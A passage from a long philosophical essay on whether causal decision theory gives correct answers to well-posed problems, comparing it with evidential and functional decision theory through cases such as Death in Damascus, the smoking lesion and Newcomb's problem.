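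At that point the formula ranks the cities equally, and its defenders disagree about what follows. Joyce permits the man to go to either. Arntzenius, on Levinstein and Soares's reading, thinks CDT ultimately determines what the man should believe but not which act is rational. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation ought to settle on an option. Levinstein and Soares object more simply that Joyce's answer permits the man to pay a dollar to flee, although he is certain that he will die wherever he goes.

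A newer proposal compares options by their degree of ratifiability, which is an act's expected utility minus that of the alternative, both calculated on the supposition that the agent performs the act. If the man is going to stay, staying is worth 0 and fleeing would have been worth 999, so staying scores −999. If he is going to flee, fleeing is worth −1 and staying would have been worth 1,000, so fleeing scores −1,001. Staying has the higher score, so it is the better choice under this rule, and the man saves the dollar. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett both favour a rule of this kind. Jack Spencer objects that in some other cases it forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than all its rivals.

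Isaac Levi would have rejected the problem, because he held that a deliberating agent has no credences about her own acts. If so, x doesn't exist. But the man needs some credence about where Death is, and his only evidence about that is evidence about himself. Joyce replied that CDT doesn't need credences about acts, but that a deliberator may sensibly have them.

All of these theorists could agree on the graph, the payoffs and Death's accuracy, and most of them would call themselves causal decision theorists. They still disagree about whether the man may flee. The causal facts and the formula together don't settle this, so the disagreement must be about rational choice. The three-premise argument can still be defended if "well-posed" excludes problems in which the agent's opinion about what she will do can change the ranking of her acts. But the argument then doesn't cover some problems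 with a complete causal graph, including Death in Damascus.

### The same argument for the rival theories

Suppose an evidential theorist borrows the argument and changes one word. She says that a well-posed problem specifies how likely each outcome *is* if the agent performs each act, meaning P(o | a). EDT recommends the act with the best expected outcome given those probabilities, and nothing else bears on the choice. She concludes that EDT gives the right answer to every well-posed problem.

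A functional decision theorist can do the same with P(o | do(my procedure returns a)). Levinstein and Soares say that FDT is structurally very similar to CDT except in its account of what depends on the agent's decision. FDT's recommendations also depend just as much on the facts the modeller supplies. In one of their examples, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. FDT recommends two-boxing, because the forecast doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. If the predictor had reached the same forecast by modelling the agent's reasoning, FDT would recommend one-boxing.

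The three arguments have the same form, and their conclusions conflict whenever the theories do. In the common-cause version of the 99% problem, each theory recommends the best act according to its own conditionals, but if one of them is uniquely right, the other two are wrong. Because this form of argument works equally well for all three theories, it can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

A causal theorist might answer that only her version uses "would" in its ordinary sense. In ordinary life, when people ask what would happen if they acted, the answer nearly always concerns what their acts would cause. But ordinary usage is less helpful in the disputed cases. Levinstein and Soares think it natural to say that if the man had gone to Aleppo, Death would have met him there, since Death is never wrong about him. On CDT's reading, Death would have stayed in Damascus and the man would have lived.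 Each reading sounds right to someone who already accepts the corresponding theory.

A better argument for CDT is that experimenters can test causal claims, while nobody has a comparable way to establish the logical dependencies that FDT needs. Levinstein and Soares concede that there is also no full theory of when two procedures are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. This is a serious reason to think that CDT is more workable than FDT. It gives little reason to prefer CDT to EDT, though, because EDT needs only the agent's conditional probabilities. It also doesn't show that an agent should consider only causal relations, even though we can establish them reliably.

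### The premise that needs defending

The argument still supports a conditional claim. If only the causal consequences of an act matter to whether an agent should perform it, and if the problem fixes the probabilities of those consequences firmly enough to rank her acts, then CDT's recommendation is correct. The second condition is a requirement on problems, but the first, which is the third premise of the original argument, is a substantive and disputed claim about rational choice.

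Some of the best support for the argument comes from cases where attending to mere evidence looks foolish. In XOR Blackmail, which Levinstein and Soares regard as fatal to EDT, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be accurate and honest finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explains that he has sent it if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't.

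She has received the letter, so paying would be a sign that her house is sound. Under EDT, the choice is therefore between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on the termites and she would be $1,000 better off refusing whether or not she has them. FDT also recommends refusing, since her procedure's output affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she gets termites.

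The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites two general arguments for CDT. Andrew Bacon shows that only an agent who follows CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, and Michael Nielsen shows that only CDT respects the value of information. These results are useful because they derive the causal rule from something else. But Bacon must also hold that the expectation of actual value is the basic quantity that should guide action, which an evidential theorist can dispute.

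The strongest cases against the premise are ones where CDT does give a definite answer. In Ahmed's Random Coin, Death again perfectly predicts where the man will go if he simply chooses a city, and going to Aleppo is free. For $1, he can buy a random coin that Death can't predict. He has a 50% chance of living if he buys the coin and lets it decide, but will certainly die if he doesn't.

CDT nevertheless advises him not to buy. Let d be his credence that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth 1,000 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth 1,000d, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. Tossing the coin gives him an even mixture of the two, minus a dollar, which is worth 499 whatever d is. This reasoning is valid, and it doesn't depend on where his deliberation settles. Yet a man who follows it knows that he is going to die and that buying the coin would have indicated an even chance of survival.

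Levinstein and Soares constructed a further case, Death on Olympus, to test causal dominance directly. The man can now stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. He values escaping Death at $1,000. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him. His payoffs are:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
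| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities dominate the mountain, because each has a higher payoff than climbing wherever Death is. Even if Death is in Aleppo, going there yields 0 and climbing yields −1. Every standard version of CDT therefore rules out climbing. A man who follows this advice dies in one of the cities with a payoff of 0, while a man who climbs dies with a payoff of 500.

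Causal theorists answer cases like these with a reply they first developed for Newcomb's problem. They say such problems reward irrationality, and that an agent's poor results don't show that she chose badly from the options she had. The climber gets 500, but given where Death is, he would have got 1,000 in either city. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can even grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting a predictor, but still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational once the boxes are in place. This position is consistent, but to accept it one must already agree that an act should be judged by what it would cause in the circumstances as they stand, which evidential and functional theorists deny.

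### Which theories count as causal

Some philosophers have tried to keep the causal rule and still get the million. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. He replaces the ordinary decision model with a "reflexive" one, which also represents how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. In the reflexive model of Newcomb's problem, the decision and its execution are separate nodes. Spohn presents one-boxing as a result "within the confines of causal decision theory".

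Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether his proposal counted as CDT. One thought it was an extension of CDT, not CDT itself, because its intention nodes were so similar to the logical nodes of timeless decision theory. The participant who had identified CDT with its formula replied that only the counterfactual reasoning was new and that the decision step was the same. In other threads, critics insisted that CDT means altering the node for the act, not for some earlier commitment, and that not everything that uses causal reasoning qualifies as CDT. One commenter claimed that CDT is defined by its incorrect causal graphs, so anyone who corrects the graph is no longer using CDT.

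Stating a decision rule in causal terms isn't enough to make it causal. Dorothy Edgington proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that the act will causally contribute to it, given that the agent performs the act. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, tests this proposal on a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a gene tends to cause both smoking and cancer. A long life is worth 10 and the joy of smoking is worth 1. The probability of cancer is 60% if the agent smokes and 20% if she quits, although smoking does nothing to cause it.

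Edgington meant her rule to recommend smoking. But the outcomes in the formula are whole packages, such as "a short life with the joy of smoking". Smoking causes the joy, so it contributes to the package even though it doesn't shorten the life. Whenever the package comes about, the act has had a hand in it, and the weight on the package is simply its probability given the act:

- Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5
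- Quit: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

The rule recommends quitting and gives the same figures as EDT, which are also the figures that would apply if smoking did cause cancer. Mohajeri argues that this happens in every decision problem. Edgington calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting, but she asked only whether smoking caused the short life, which is one part of the package.

The conclusion of the triviality argument depends on how strictly CDT is defined. If any rule with the form Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o) counts as CDT, the second premise holds, but CDT no longer gives a fixed recommendation in Newcomb's problem, because whether it recommends one-boxing depends on how the graph is drawn. If CDT also requires that the arrows represent physical influence and that the intervention be on the act itself, it recommends two-boxing when the choice can't influence the contents of the box. Its defenders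 must then explain why decisions should be based on those arrows.

The strict definition is closer to what the founders of CDT meant, and it allows a fairly simple test for unorthodox graphs. If an arrow from the agent's decision to the forecast means that the decision physically influences the forecast, then a theorist who uses it is still applying CDT, and her opponents should argue with her about the facts of the story. If the arrow means only that the predictor worked through the same procedure as the agent, then she is using a functional decision rule written in causal notation. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, reaches one-boxing by explicitly supplementing causal models with non-causal knowledge, so its recommendation doesn't rest on the causal facts alone.

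## Whether a probability distribution alone can state a decision problem

Evidential decision theorists think a problem in Jeffrey's format, which has utilities and probabilities but no causal arrows, can be complete. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain the intuition in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Someone who wants to know how much utility an act would bring should consider only the worlds where she performs it, and in those worlds the probability of any fact K is P(K | act).

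When EDT seems to give bad advice, its defenders can say that the probabilities were wrong. In the forum argument about translating vignettes, one defender of EDT held that confusing correlation with causation is a mistake about what to believe, not about how to choose. If an agent expects an outcome to accompany her act and it repeatedly doesn't, her conditional probability was wrong, and she should correct it before applying any rule. This is mathematically possible because a joint distribution can assign any value to P(outcome | act), including the one a causal theorist would calculate with an intervention.

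A conditional probability is also a forecast, and people can check a forecast without agreeing about which act is rational. This defence would be poor if a bad recommendation were the only sign of a wrong probability.

### One distribution, two graphs

Causal theorists object that a distribution can leave out what the agent needs to know. Two stories from the same forum argument illustrate this. In the first, a chain (a → b → c), drinking near a cliff makes people fall, and falling kills them. In the second, a fork (a ← b → c), a lesion makes people smoke and also gives them cancer.

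The two graphs can fit the same probabilities. In an invented example, half of all people do a. 80% of people who do a have b, compared with 20% of those who don't. 90% of people with b suffer c, compared with 10% of those without it. Once we know whether someone has b, learning whether they do a doesn't change the probability of c. Under both graphs, P(c | a) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and P(c | not a) is 26%.

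The two graphs differ in what happens under intervention. In the chain, making someone do a gives her a 74% chance of c, but in the fork it leaves her chance of having b at 50%, so her chance of c is 50% whether she does a or not. The drinker should therefore stop drinking near cliffs, while the smoker can't protect herself by quitting. More observations of a, b and c would not show which graph is right, and EDT, applied directly to the distribution the graphs share, treats the two cases alike.

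An evidentialist can reply that the figures describe drinkers and smokers in general, whereas EDT requires the agent's probabilities for her own case. If the agent learns that the graph is a fork, and sees no connection between the lesion and how she is now deciding, her own P(cancer | I smoke) should be 50%. She can therefore form different beliefs about herself from two graphs that imply the same distribution over other people. The same reply applies to the two versions of Newcomb's problem with identical probabilities, but the evidentialist may see no reason to change the figures there.

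### A treatment that looks harmful

A critic of EDT in that argument offered a test case from medicine. Some patients with HIV receive an antiretroviral treatment in two stages. The first dose is assigned at random. A doctor later takes a health reading and uses it to decide who gets the second. The patients' underlying health, which nobody records, affects both the reading and their chance of dying. The problem is to decide whether a new patient should get the treatment.

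Here is a version with invented numbers. Half the patients are frail and half are robust. Without treatment, 80% of the frail and 20% of the robust die, and each dose lowers any patient's risk by 5 percentage points. After a first dose, 60% of the frail and 20% of the robust have a poor reading. Without one, the figures are 80% and 40%. The doctor gives the second dose to 90% of patients with a poor reading and 10% of those with a good one. If 1,000 patients get the first dose and 1,000 don't, the records of those who got both doses or neither look like this:

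| Doses | Reading | Patients with that first dose and reading | Of these, patients with both doses or neither | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Poor | 400 | 360 | 198 (55%) |
| Both | Good | 600 | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Neither | Poor | 600 | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| Neither | Good | 400 | 360 | 126 (35%) |

Of the 420 patients who got both doses, 216 (51%) died. Of the 420 who got neither, 162 (39%) died. Someone who conditions only on treatment will conclude that the drug kills people, though it lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points. It seems harmful because the doctor mostly gave the second dose to patients who already looked ill.

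If we compare patients with the same reading, the drug looks helpful, but only half as helpful as it is. Among those with a poor reading, 55% die with both doses and 60% with neither. Among those with a good reading, 30% die with both and 35% with neither. A poor reading is a worse sign in someone who has already had a dose. Of patients with a poor reading, 75% are frail if they had the first dose, compared with 67% if they didn't, so the comparison still mixes the drug's effect with the effect of hidden health.

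The causal calculation, which epidemiologists call the g-formula, is:

P(death | do(first, second)) = Σ P(death | first, reading, second) × P(reading | first)

The calculation weights each death rate by how common the reading was after that first-dose decision, not by how often the doctor's later decision matched the reading. The death rate is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40% with two doses and 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50% with none. This recovers the full 10-point difference without anybody measuring the patients' underlying health.

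Every number on the right-hand side is a conditional probability from the records, but we need the graph to know that these are the right numbers to combine. The formula works because a randomiser chose the first dose and the doctor chose the second using only the first dose and the reading. If the doctor had also used an unrecorded observation about the patients' health, the same records could have arisen even if the second dose had no effect.

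A defender of EDT answered by putting an EDT agent in the doctor's place. Suppose she has given the first dose and sees a poor reading. She expects a 55% chance of death if she gives the second dose and 60% if she doesn't, so she gives it. She would also give it after a good reading, and after either reading if she had withheld the first dose. Since she can predict this at the outset, she calculates the patient's probability of death if she gives the first dose as 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 30% = 40%, compared with 45% if she withholds it. She therefore gives both doses, and her calculation is the g-formula.

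She reached this result by keeping the recorded death rates and the recorded frequencies of each reading, while discarding the doctor's habit of treating the patients who looked worst. The critic responded that she needed causal knowledge to decide which probabilities to keep, and that a theory that uses such knowledge is just CDT with a different name. The defender pointed out that if half the records had been about hamsters, she would have discarded those too, and nobody would attribute that choice to her decision theory.

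The defender's answer about how she chooses is the better one, because her rule still ranks acts by P(outcome | act). But the critic is right about where her probabilities came from. From the records alone, she would have forecast a 51% death rate for patients she treated, when only 40% of them would have died.

### What the smoking lesion story leaves out

In the smoking lesion problem, it is harder to say which probability is wrong. The best-known answer is the reply that the agent can already feel her desire to smoke. Ellery Eells developed it in 1982 as the "tickle defence", the "tickle" being the desire. In terms of probability, the desire "screens off" the lesion from the act:

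P(lesion | desire and smoke) = P(lesion | desire and abstain)

Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 have the lesion. Of these, 450 crave cigarettes, compared with 50 of the people without it. With or without the lesion, 80% of those who crave cigarettes smoke, and so do 20% of those who don't. Of the 500 smokers, 370 (74%) have the lesion, compared with 26% of non-smokers. But among people with the craving, 360 of the 400 smokers and 90 of the 100 non-smokers have the lesion, which is 90% of both groups. If a woman knows that she has the craving, abstaining gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke.

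The defence assumes that the agent knows what she wants and that the lesion affects her choice only through what she wants. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* imagined a lesion that also weakens people's resistance and makes them good at talking themselves into a cigarette. Suppose that, among people who crave cigarettes, 90% of those with the lesion smoke but only 50% of those without it do, and that 94% of the smokers and 64% of the abstainers have the lesion. Smoking is then further evidence of the lesion, even for an agent who already knows she has the craving. The commenter thought she should abstain, as in a Newcomb problem, and another reader replied that she should still smoke because choosing to smoke doesn't cause cancer.

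Some evidentialists have extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows enough about her own beliefs, desires and deliberation, her act may reveal nothing more about the prediction, and EDT will then recommend taking both boxes. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that critics have argued that such attempts to reconcile EDT with causal decision theory fail, but builds on a more recent attempt by Simon Huttegger that models deliberation. Other theorists rule the defence out by stipulation. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, includes in Newcomb's problem the condition that nothing the participant knows, including any initial inclination, should change her confidence that the predictor is right, whichever act she considers. The smoking lesion story has no such condition, so it leaves open whether the agent's self-knowledge makes the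 correlation disappear.

The forum defender objects to using a reference class (the group of people whose statistics the agent applies to herself) made up of people who choose by other methods. If everyone followed plain EDT, had the same preferences, and didn't know whether they had the lesion, they would all reason alike and abstain. Smoking would then not be correlated with the lesion, so there would be no reason to abstain.

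*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) allows for this reply because it distinguishes the actual average utility of smokers in a population from an agent's own model of that average, and defines both EDT and CDT in terms of the agent's model. A correlation in the population therefore affects what EDT recommends only if it affects what the agent believes.

Still, an agent can't ignore data just because they are about people who decide differently. Nearly all our evidence about falling off cliffs comes from people who weren't applying EDT when they fell. She should keep the correlation between falling and death, because a fall injures people however they came to fall, but she has reason to doubt the correlation between smoking and the lesion, because it depends on how people come to smoke. If she uses only data about people who decide exactly as she does, she may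 have none left, and EDT's formula doesn't specify which correlations to carry over from a wider group.

The discussion of *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* includes two ways to complete the story. In one, a gene affects smoking only through preferences that the agent already knows about, so EDT recommends smoking. In the other, a malicious predictor examines an embryo, works out whether the child will grow up to smoke, and if so inserts a cancer-causing lesion. This version still has a lesion correlated with smoking and cancer, but it works like Newcomb's problem, so EDT recommends abstaining. Yudkowsky and Soares also had to add detail to apply FDT to the story. They assumed that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, so that her act comes from one of two procedures. They still needed probabilities for the lesion and for each procedure's output.

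CDT recommends smoking in both completions, but its recommendation can also depend on how the agent forms her beliefs. In the post's main example, from the philosopher Andy Egan, a rare gene causes people to smoke and makes smoking dangerous for them. Suppose that 1% of people have the gene, smoking gives 80% of them cancer, cancer lowers utility by 10 units, and smoking raises it by 1. An agent who uses the 1% figure calculates an expected loss from cancer of 0.01 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.08 if she smokes, so CDT recommends smoking. If she notices that she is strongly inclined to smoke and concludes that she is 90% likely to have the gene, the expected loss rises to 7.2 and CDT recommends abstaining. One commenter observed that epidemiologists have a standard quantity for this purpose, the "effect of treatment on the treated", which is the effect of an act on the kind of people who would naturally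 choose it.

### Leaving a machine alone

On a causal theorist's account, the tickle defence works because the tickle lies on the path between the act and a common cause of the act and the outcome. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that EDT can't imitate all causal reasoning by conditioning on such variables. Suppose your computer works most of the time but occasionally freezes. You have no technical expertise, and there is no repair shop nearby. It is better to leave the computer alone, because that won't change its chance of working and meddling will lower it.

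Vassend's formal version is a machine with two internal switches, U and X, which works if and only if they are in the same state. U influences X. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either state and X matches it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. If you force X into one state, U no longer influences it, and the machine works only 50% of the time. If you had only observed X in that state, the machine would still have had a 90% chance of working, because U would probably have matched it.

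To express this reasoning in EDT's terms, Vassend requires two things of the agent's probabilities:

- P(works | leave it alone) = P(works)
- P(works | force X) < P(works), whichever state she forces X into

These requirements conflict if meddling has a probability above zero. P(works) is an average of the probabilities conditional on each act, weighted by how likely she is to perform it, so if one of them equals the average, the others can't all be below it. Vassend doesn't assume that agents have probabilities for their own acts, only that their other probabilities must be consistent with some such assignment. The proof must also assume that this assignment gives meddling some probability. If it gives all the probability to leaving the machine alone, both requirements can hold, since Vassend's framework permits conditional probabilities for acts of probability zero.

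An agent who might meddle can avoid the contradiction by giving up the first requirement, as one of Vassend's reviewers suggested. If she is 80% likely to leave the machine alone, its overall chance of working is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, and learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 90%. Vassend thinks this is a real drawback. If your computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, it seems natural to give it a two-thirds chance of getting through next week. Under EDT, two-thirds has to be the probability conditional on your leaving it alone, and the unconditional probability depends on how likely you are to meddle.

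This drawback seems minor. The computer's record comes from weeks when nobody meddled with it, so it is natural to use the record as evidence about similar weeks. An EDT agent has to compare 90% with 50% to choose correctly, and she doesn't need the 82%.

Other readers of Vassend's drafts objected that EDT can get the right answer if the modeller adds the agent's act to the graph, with an arrow to X, and reads off the conditional probabilities. Vassend agrees that this gives the right probabilities but asks what justifies them. The modeller found them by comparing the undisturbed machine with the machine after an intervention, which is causal reasoning. If evidentialists may use any probabilities they like, they could set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)), and their dispute with causal theorists would disappear.

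Vassend's example shows that EDT's formula alone doesn't fully explain why the act is right, though it doesn't show that EDT chooses the wrong act. This incompleteness matters if a decision theory should also say what its agents ought to believe. Borchert, in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues against the common assumption that decision theorists can ignore what agents ought to believe and work with whatever credences those agents have.

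### Where the causal information belongs

If the problem statement gives the agent's own probabilities conditional on each act, EDT needs no further causal information. If it gives only medical records, population statistics or a vignette, somebody has to work out what the agent should believe about her own case, and this usually takes causal knowledge. A table of how often smokers get cancer is therefore not a well-posed problem even for EDT. Some modified versions of EDT need the problem statement to include causal information as well as the agent's conditional probabilities. *Egan and Agents*, for example, proposes that the agent look for a feature that matters to her, correlates with her acts and is causally independent of them, and then hold that feature fixed. To do this, she has to know which features are causally independent of her acts.

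CDT always requires causal information, but a probability function can contain it. Lewis's dependency hypotheses are propositions about how outcomes depend causally on an agent's acts, and the agent can assign them probabilities like any other propositions. If the modeller identifies these propositions, EDT and CDT can use the same function. CDT weights each hypothesis K by P(K), while EDT weights it by P(K | act), so adding causal facts to EDT's inputs doesn't turn it into CDT.

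The difference is easily lost when causal theorists use counterfactuals instead. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that once an agent updates on which act she performs, her credence that the act would lead to a given state becomes the conditional probability of that state given the act. A causal theorist therefore has to use the agent's credences from before she updates on her choice.

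In the embryo story, suppose a woman knows exactly how the predictor works and that people who deliberate as she does nearly always have the lesion if they smoke and nearly always lack it if they abstain. Her probabilities are correct and she has made no mistake about causes, but according to EDT she should still abstain. A causal theorist who disagrees must therefore object to EDT's rule.

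## Which causal structure Newcomb's story describes

The embryo story explained how the predictor worked, but Newcomb's story doesn't. The agent knows that the predictor has an excellent record and has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, but she doesn't know what connects its forecasts to people's choices. CDT needs a causal graph, so somebody has to supply that connection. If more than one graph fits the story, one-boxers and two-boxers might be giving correct answers to different problems.

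Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that this explains the whole dispute. Benford, a physicist who wrote several papers with Newcomb, often discussed the problem with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

### Two ways to factor one distribution

Wolpert and Benford's analysis has two variables, the agent's choice and the prediction. The rules of probability let us write their joint distribution in two ways:

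- P(choice, prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)
- P(choice, prediction) = P(choice | prediction) × P(prediction)

Wolpert and Benford then treat each factor as something that either the agent or the predictor sets. The agent picks a probability z, from 0 to 1, of taking both boxes, rather than picking an act directly.

The one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, uses the factorisation that starts from P(prediction | choice). The predictor sets that factor, which is its accuracy, and nothing the agent does can change it. She sets P(choice). If the accuracy is 99%, her expected payoff is:

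z × $11,000 + (1 − z) × $990,000

This is highest when z = 0, so she takes one box.

The two-boxer, whom they call Realist, uses the other factorisation. The predictor sets P(prediction), and the agent sets P(choice | prediction). She doesn't know the prediction, so she has to choose in the same way whatever it was, which makes P(choice | prediction) equal to P(choice). If r is the probability that the predictor forecast one box, her expected payoff is:

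r × $1,000,000 + z × $1,000

This is highest when z = 1, whatever r is, so she takes both boxes.

The one-boxer and the two-boxer both maximise expected payoff. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the dominance principle and the principle of maximising expected utility don't conflict in Newcomb's problem. In their view, dominance reasoning gives the right answer in the two-boxer's game and doesn't apply in the one-boxer's.

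### Why the two games can't be combined

Wolpert and Benford then prove that no single game can have both sets of features. Let α be the predictor's accuracy for both choices. The four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | Agent takes both boxes | Agent takes one box |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecasts both boxes | αz | (1 − α)(1 − z) |
| Predictor forecasts one box | (1 − α)z | α(1 − z) |

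In the two-boxer's game, the choice is independent of the prediction, so the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing must be the same in both rows. If z is strictly between 0 and 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², so α = 1/2. So if the predictor does better than chance, the choice can be independent of the prediction only if the agent is certain to two-box or certain to one-box.

Suppose, for example, that the prediction is independent of the choice and the predictor forecasts two-boxing 70% of the time. Its forecasts will be correct for 70% of two-boxers and 30% of one-boxers. Under independence, these two accuracy rates always add up to 100%, but in the usual version of the story each is 99%.

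A longer version of the paper, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), examines three ways of merging the games. It defines a game as "proper" if every combination of strategies produces exactly one joint distribution, and as "over-played" if some combination produces none. The first merger lets the agent set P(choice) and the predictor set P(prediction), with the two independent, which is the two-boxer's game. The second lets the agent ignore the prediction and lets the predictor fix its own accuracy, and it is over-played. For example, if the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction was, no predictor can always be right about her. The third gives both parties all their strategies from both games. It is also over-played, because the agent's strategy would determine how often a perfect predictor forecasts each act, and in the two-boxer's game she has no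 control over that.

Wolpert and Benford infer that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone says which game the agent is playing, and that it then has a unique correct answer. They call the predictor's accuracy a red herring, since the games conflict at any accuracy above chance. Accuracy still matters within the one-boxer's game, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

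### Correlation through a common cause

Wolpert and Benford's argument relies on causal information, although they say they need only probability theory and the axioms of expected utility, and no controversial concept such as causality. Anyone can factor any joint distribution in both ways, so the factorisations themselves don't conflict. The conflict is over who sets which factor and what stays fixed while the agent varies her strategy, which is causal information. The proof also allows two strategies, certain one-boxing and certain two-boxing. To exclude these as well, Wolpert and Benford have to add the causal claim that the agent's strategy doesn't affect P(prediction) in the two-boxer's game.

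A two-boxer can also deny that she is playing Realist's game. She thinks her choice has no influence on the prediction, but she can still accept that the two are correlated. According to Wolpert and Benford, there are only two networks to consider because there are only two variables. If we add a third variable d, for the agent's disposition, we get another option:

P(choice, prediction) = Σ P(d) × P(choice | d) × P(prediction | d)

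Suppose that half of all people are disposed to take one box and half to take two, that 90% act on their disposition, and that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 95% of the time. The prediction is right when the person acts on their disposition and the predictor reads it correctly, or when neither happens, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Neither the choice nor the prediction influences the other. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that the paper neglected the possibility of a common influence on the agent's act and the predictor's.

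There are four simple graphs to compare with the story:

| Graph | Can the predictor be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers alike? | Are the contents beyond the agent's influence? | CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link between choice and prediction | No | Yes | Two boxes |
| Common cause of choice and prediction | Yes | Yes | Two boxes |
| Arrow from choice to prediction | Yes | No | One box |
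| Arrow from prediction to choice | Yes | Yes | Two boxes |

The graph with no link could still fit a predictor with high overall accuracy. If 99% of players take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two boxes is right 99% of the time, although it is wrong about every one-boxer. A careful version of the story therefore has to give the accuracy for each choice separately, and this graph can't explain high accuracy for both.

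An arrow from the choice to the prediction would explain the predictor's accuracy, but the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the influence would have to run backwards in time. An arrow from the prediction to the choice would explain the accuracy without backwards causation. For example, the predictor might fill the box and then secretly drug the agent to make the forecast come true. Nothing in the story suggests this, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes anyway, because intervening on the choice deletes the arrow from the prediction.

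The common-cause graph therefore fits the story best. Spohn reports that Ellery Eells reached it from Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither influences the other, they must have a common cause. The graph's drawback is that the agent has to accept that she will almost certainly do what she was already disposed to do. Even a predictor that reads dispositions perfectly can't be 99% accurate unless people act on their dispositions at least 99% of the time.

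Some philosophers defend an arrow from the choice to the prediction without claiming that a signal travels into the past. Gallow's review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed* describes Huw Price and Yang Liu's case for this arrow. They favour an agency theory of causation, on which C causes E if it would be rational for someone who wanted only E to bring about C. If taking one box is a rational way to get the million, then it counts as a cause of the million, and CDT agrees with EDT. But on this theory, we have to know whether one-boxing is rational before we can draw the arrow, so the graph can't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers.

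### Reversing the time order

Wolpert and Benford use equations that don't include time. They conclude that the paradox and its resolution would be the same if the "prediction" came after the choice, even if the predictor just watched what the agent did. In this reversed version, the one-boxer worries that the predictor can observe her choice accurately, while the two-boxer assumes that she can hide it completely, so that the predictor can only guess.

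The equations stay the same, but a causal theorist's reasons for choosing one graph over another change. If the predictor watches the choice and then fills the box, there is an ordinary causal arrow from the choice to the contents. CDT then recommends taking one box, as it did with the sensor, and a sensible two-boxer would agree. In the original story, the predictor fills the box before the choice, and this time order is the two-boxer's best evidence that the arrow is missing.

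Time order is only evidence of causal structure, though. Spohn points out that the argument for two-boxing needs the prediction to be causally independent of the act, and that putting the prediction first merely makes this independence vivid. Suppose a machine scans the agent's brain at noon, she chooses at one o'clock, and at two o'clock a computer uses only the scan to determine whether she gets the million. The prediction comes after the choice, but the choice doesn't influence it, so CDT still recommends taking the extra thousand.

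### Deciding before the prediction

Spohn was a convinced two-boxer from 1976. When people asked why two-boxers weren't rich, he accepted the usual answer that the problem rewards irrationality, but he later found this answer self-pitying and wrong. His argument that causal theorists should take one box depends on when the agent decides.

The ordinary decision graph for Newcomb's problem has one arrow from the act to the payoff and another from the prediction to the payoff. No arrows lead into the act, because Spohn thinks an agent who is still deliberating shouldn't treat her options as events to predict. This graph leaves out her decision, but Spohn's reflexive graphs include it as a separate node. In those graphs, each act's only direct cause is a single decision node, but a decision can have other effects besides the act.

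Spohn introduces this with Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether you drink. If you can only decide at noon, you'll have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it is hard to form the intention the night before. But if you can decide before midnight, deciding to drink causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking, so you get $10,000 and a few hours of illness.

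Newcomb's problem has two candidate reflexive graphs. In the graph Eells used, an unknown factor separately influences the prediction and the agent's decision, and the decision causes her act. This is the tickle defence again, in which the agent should take both boxes because she knows her own decision situation. In Spohn's graph, the decision causes both the act and the prediction, so deciding on one box helps bring about the million, and every arrow still runs forward in time.

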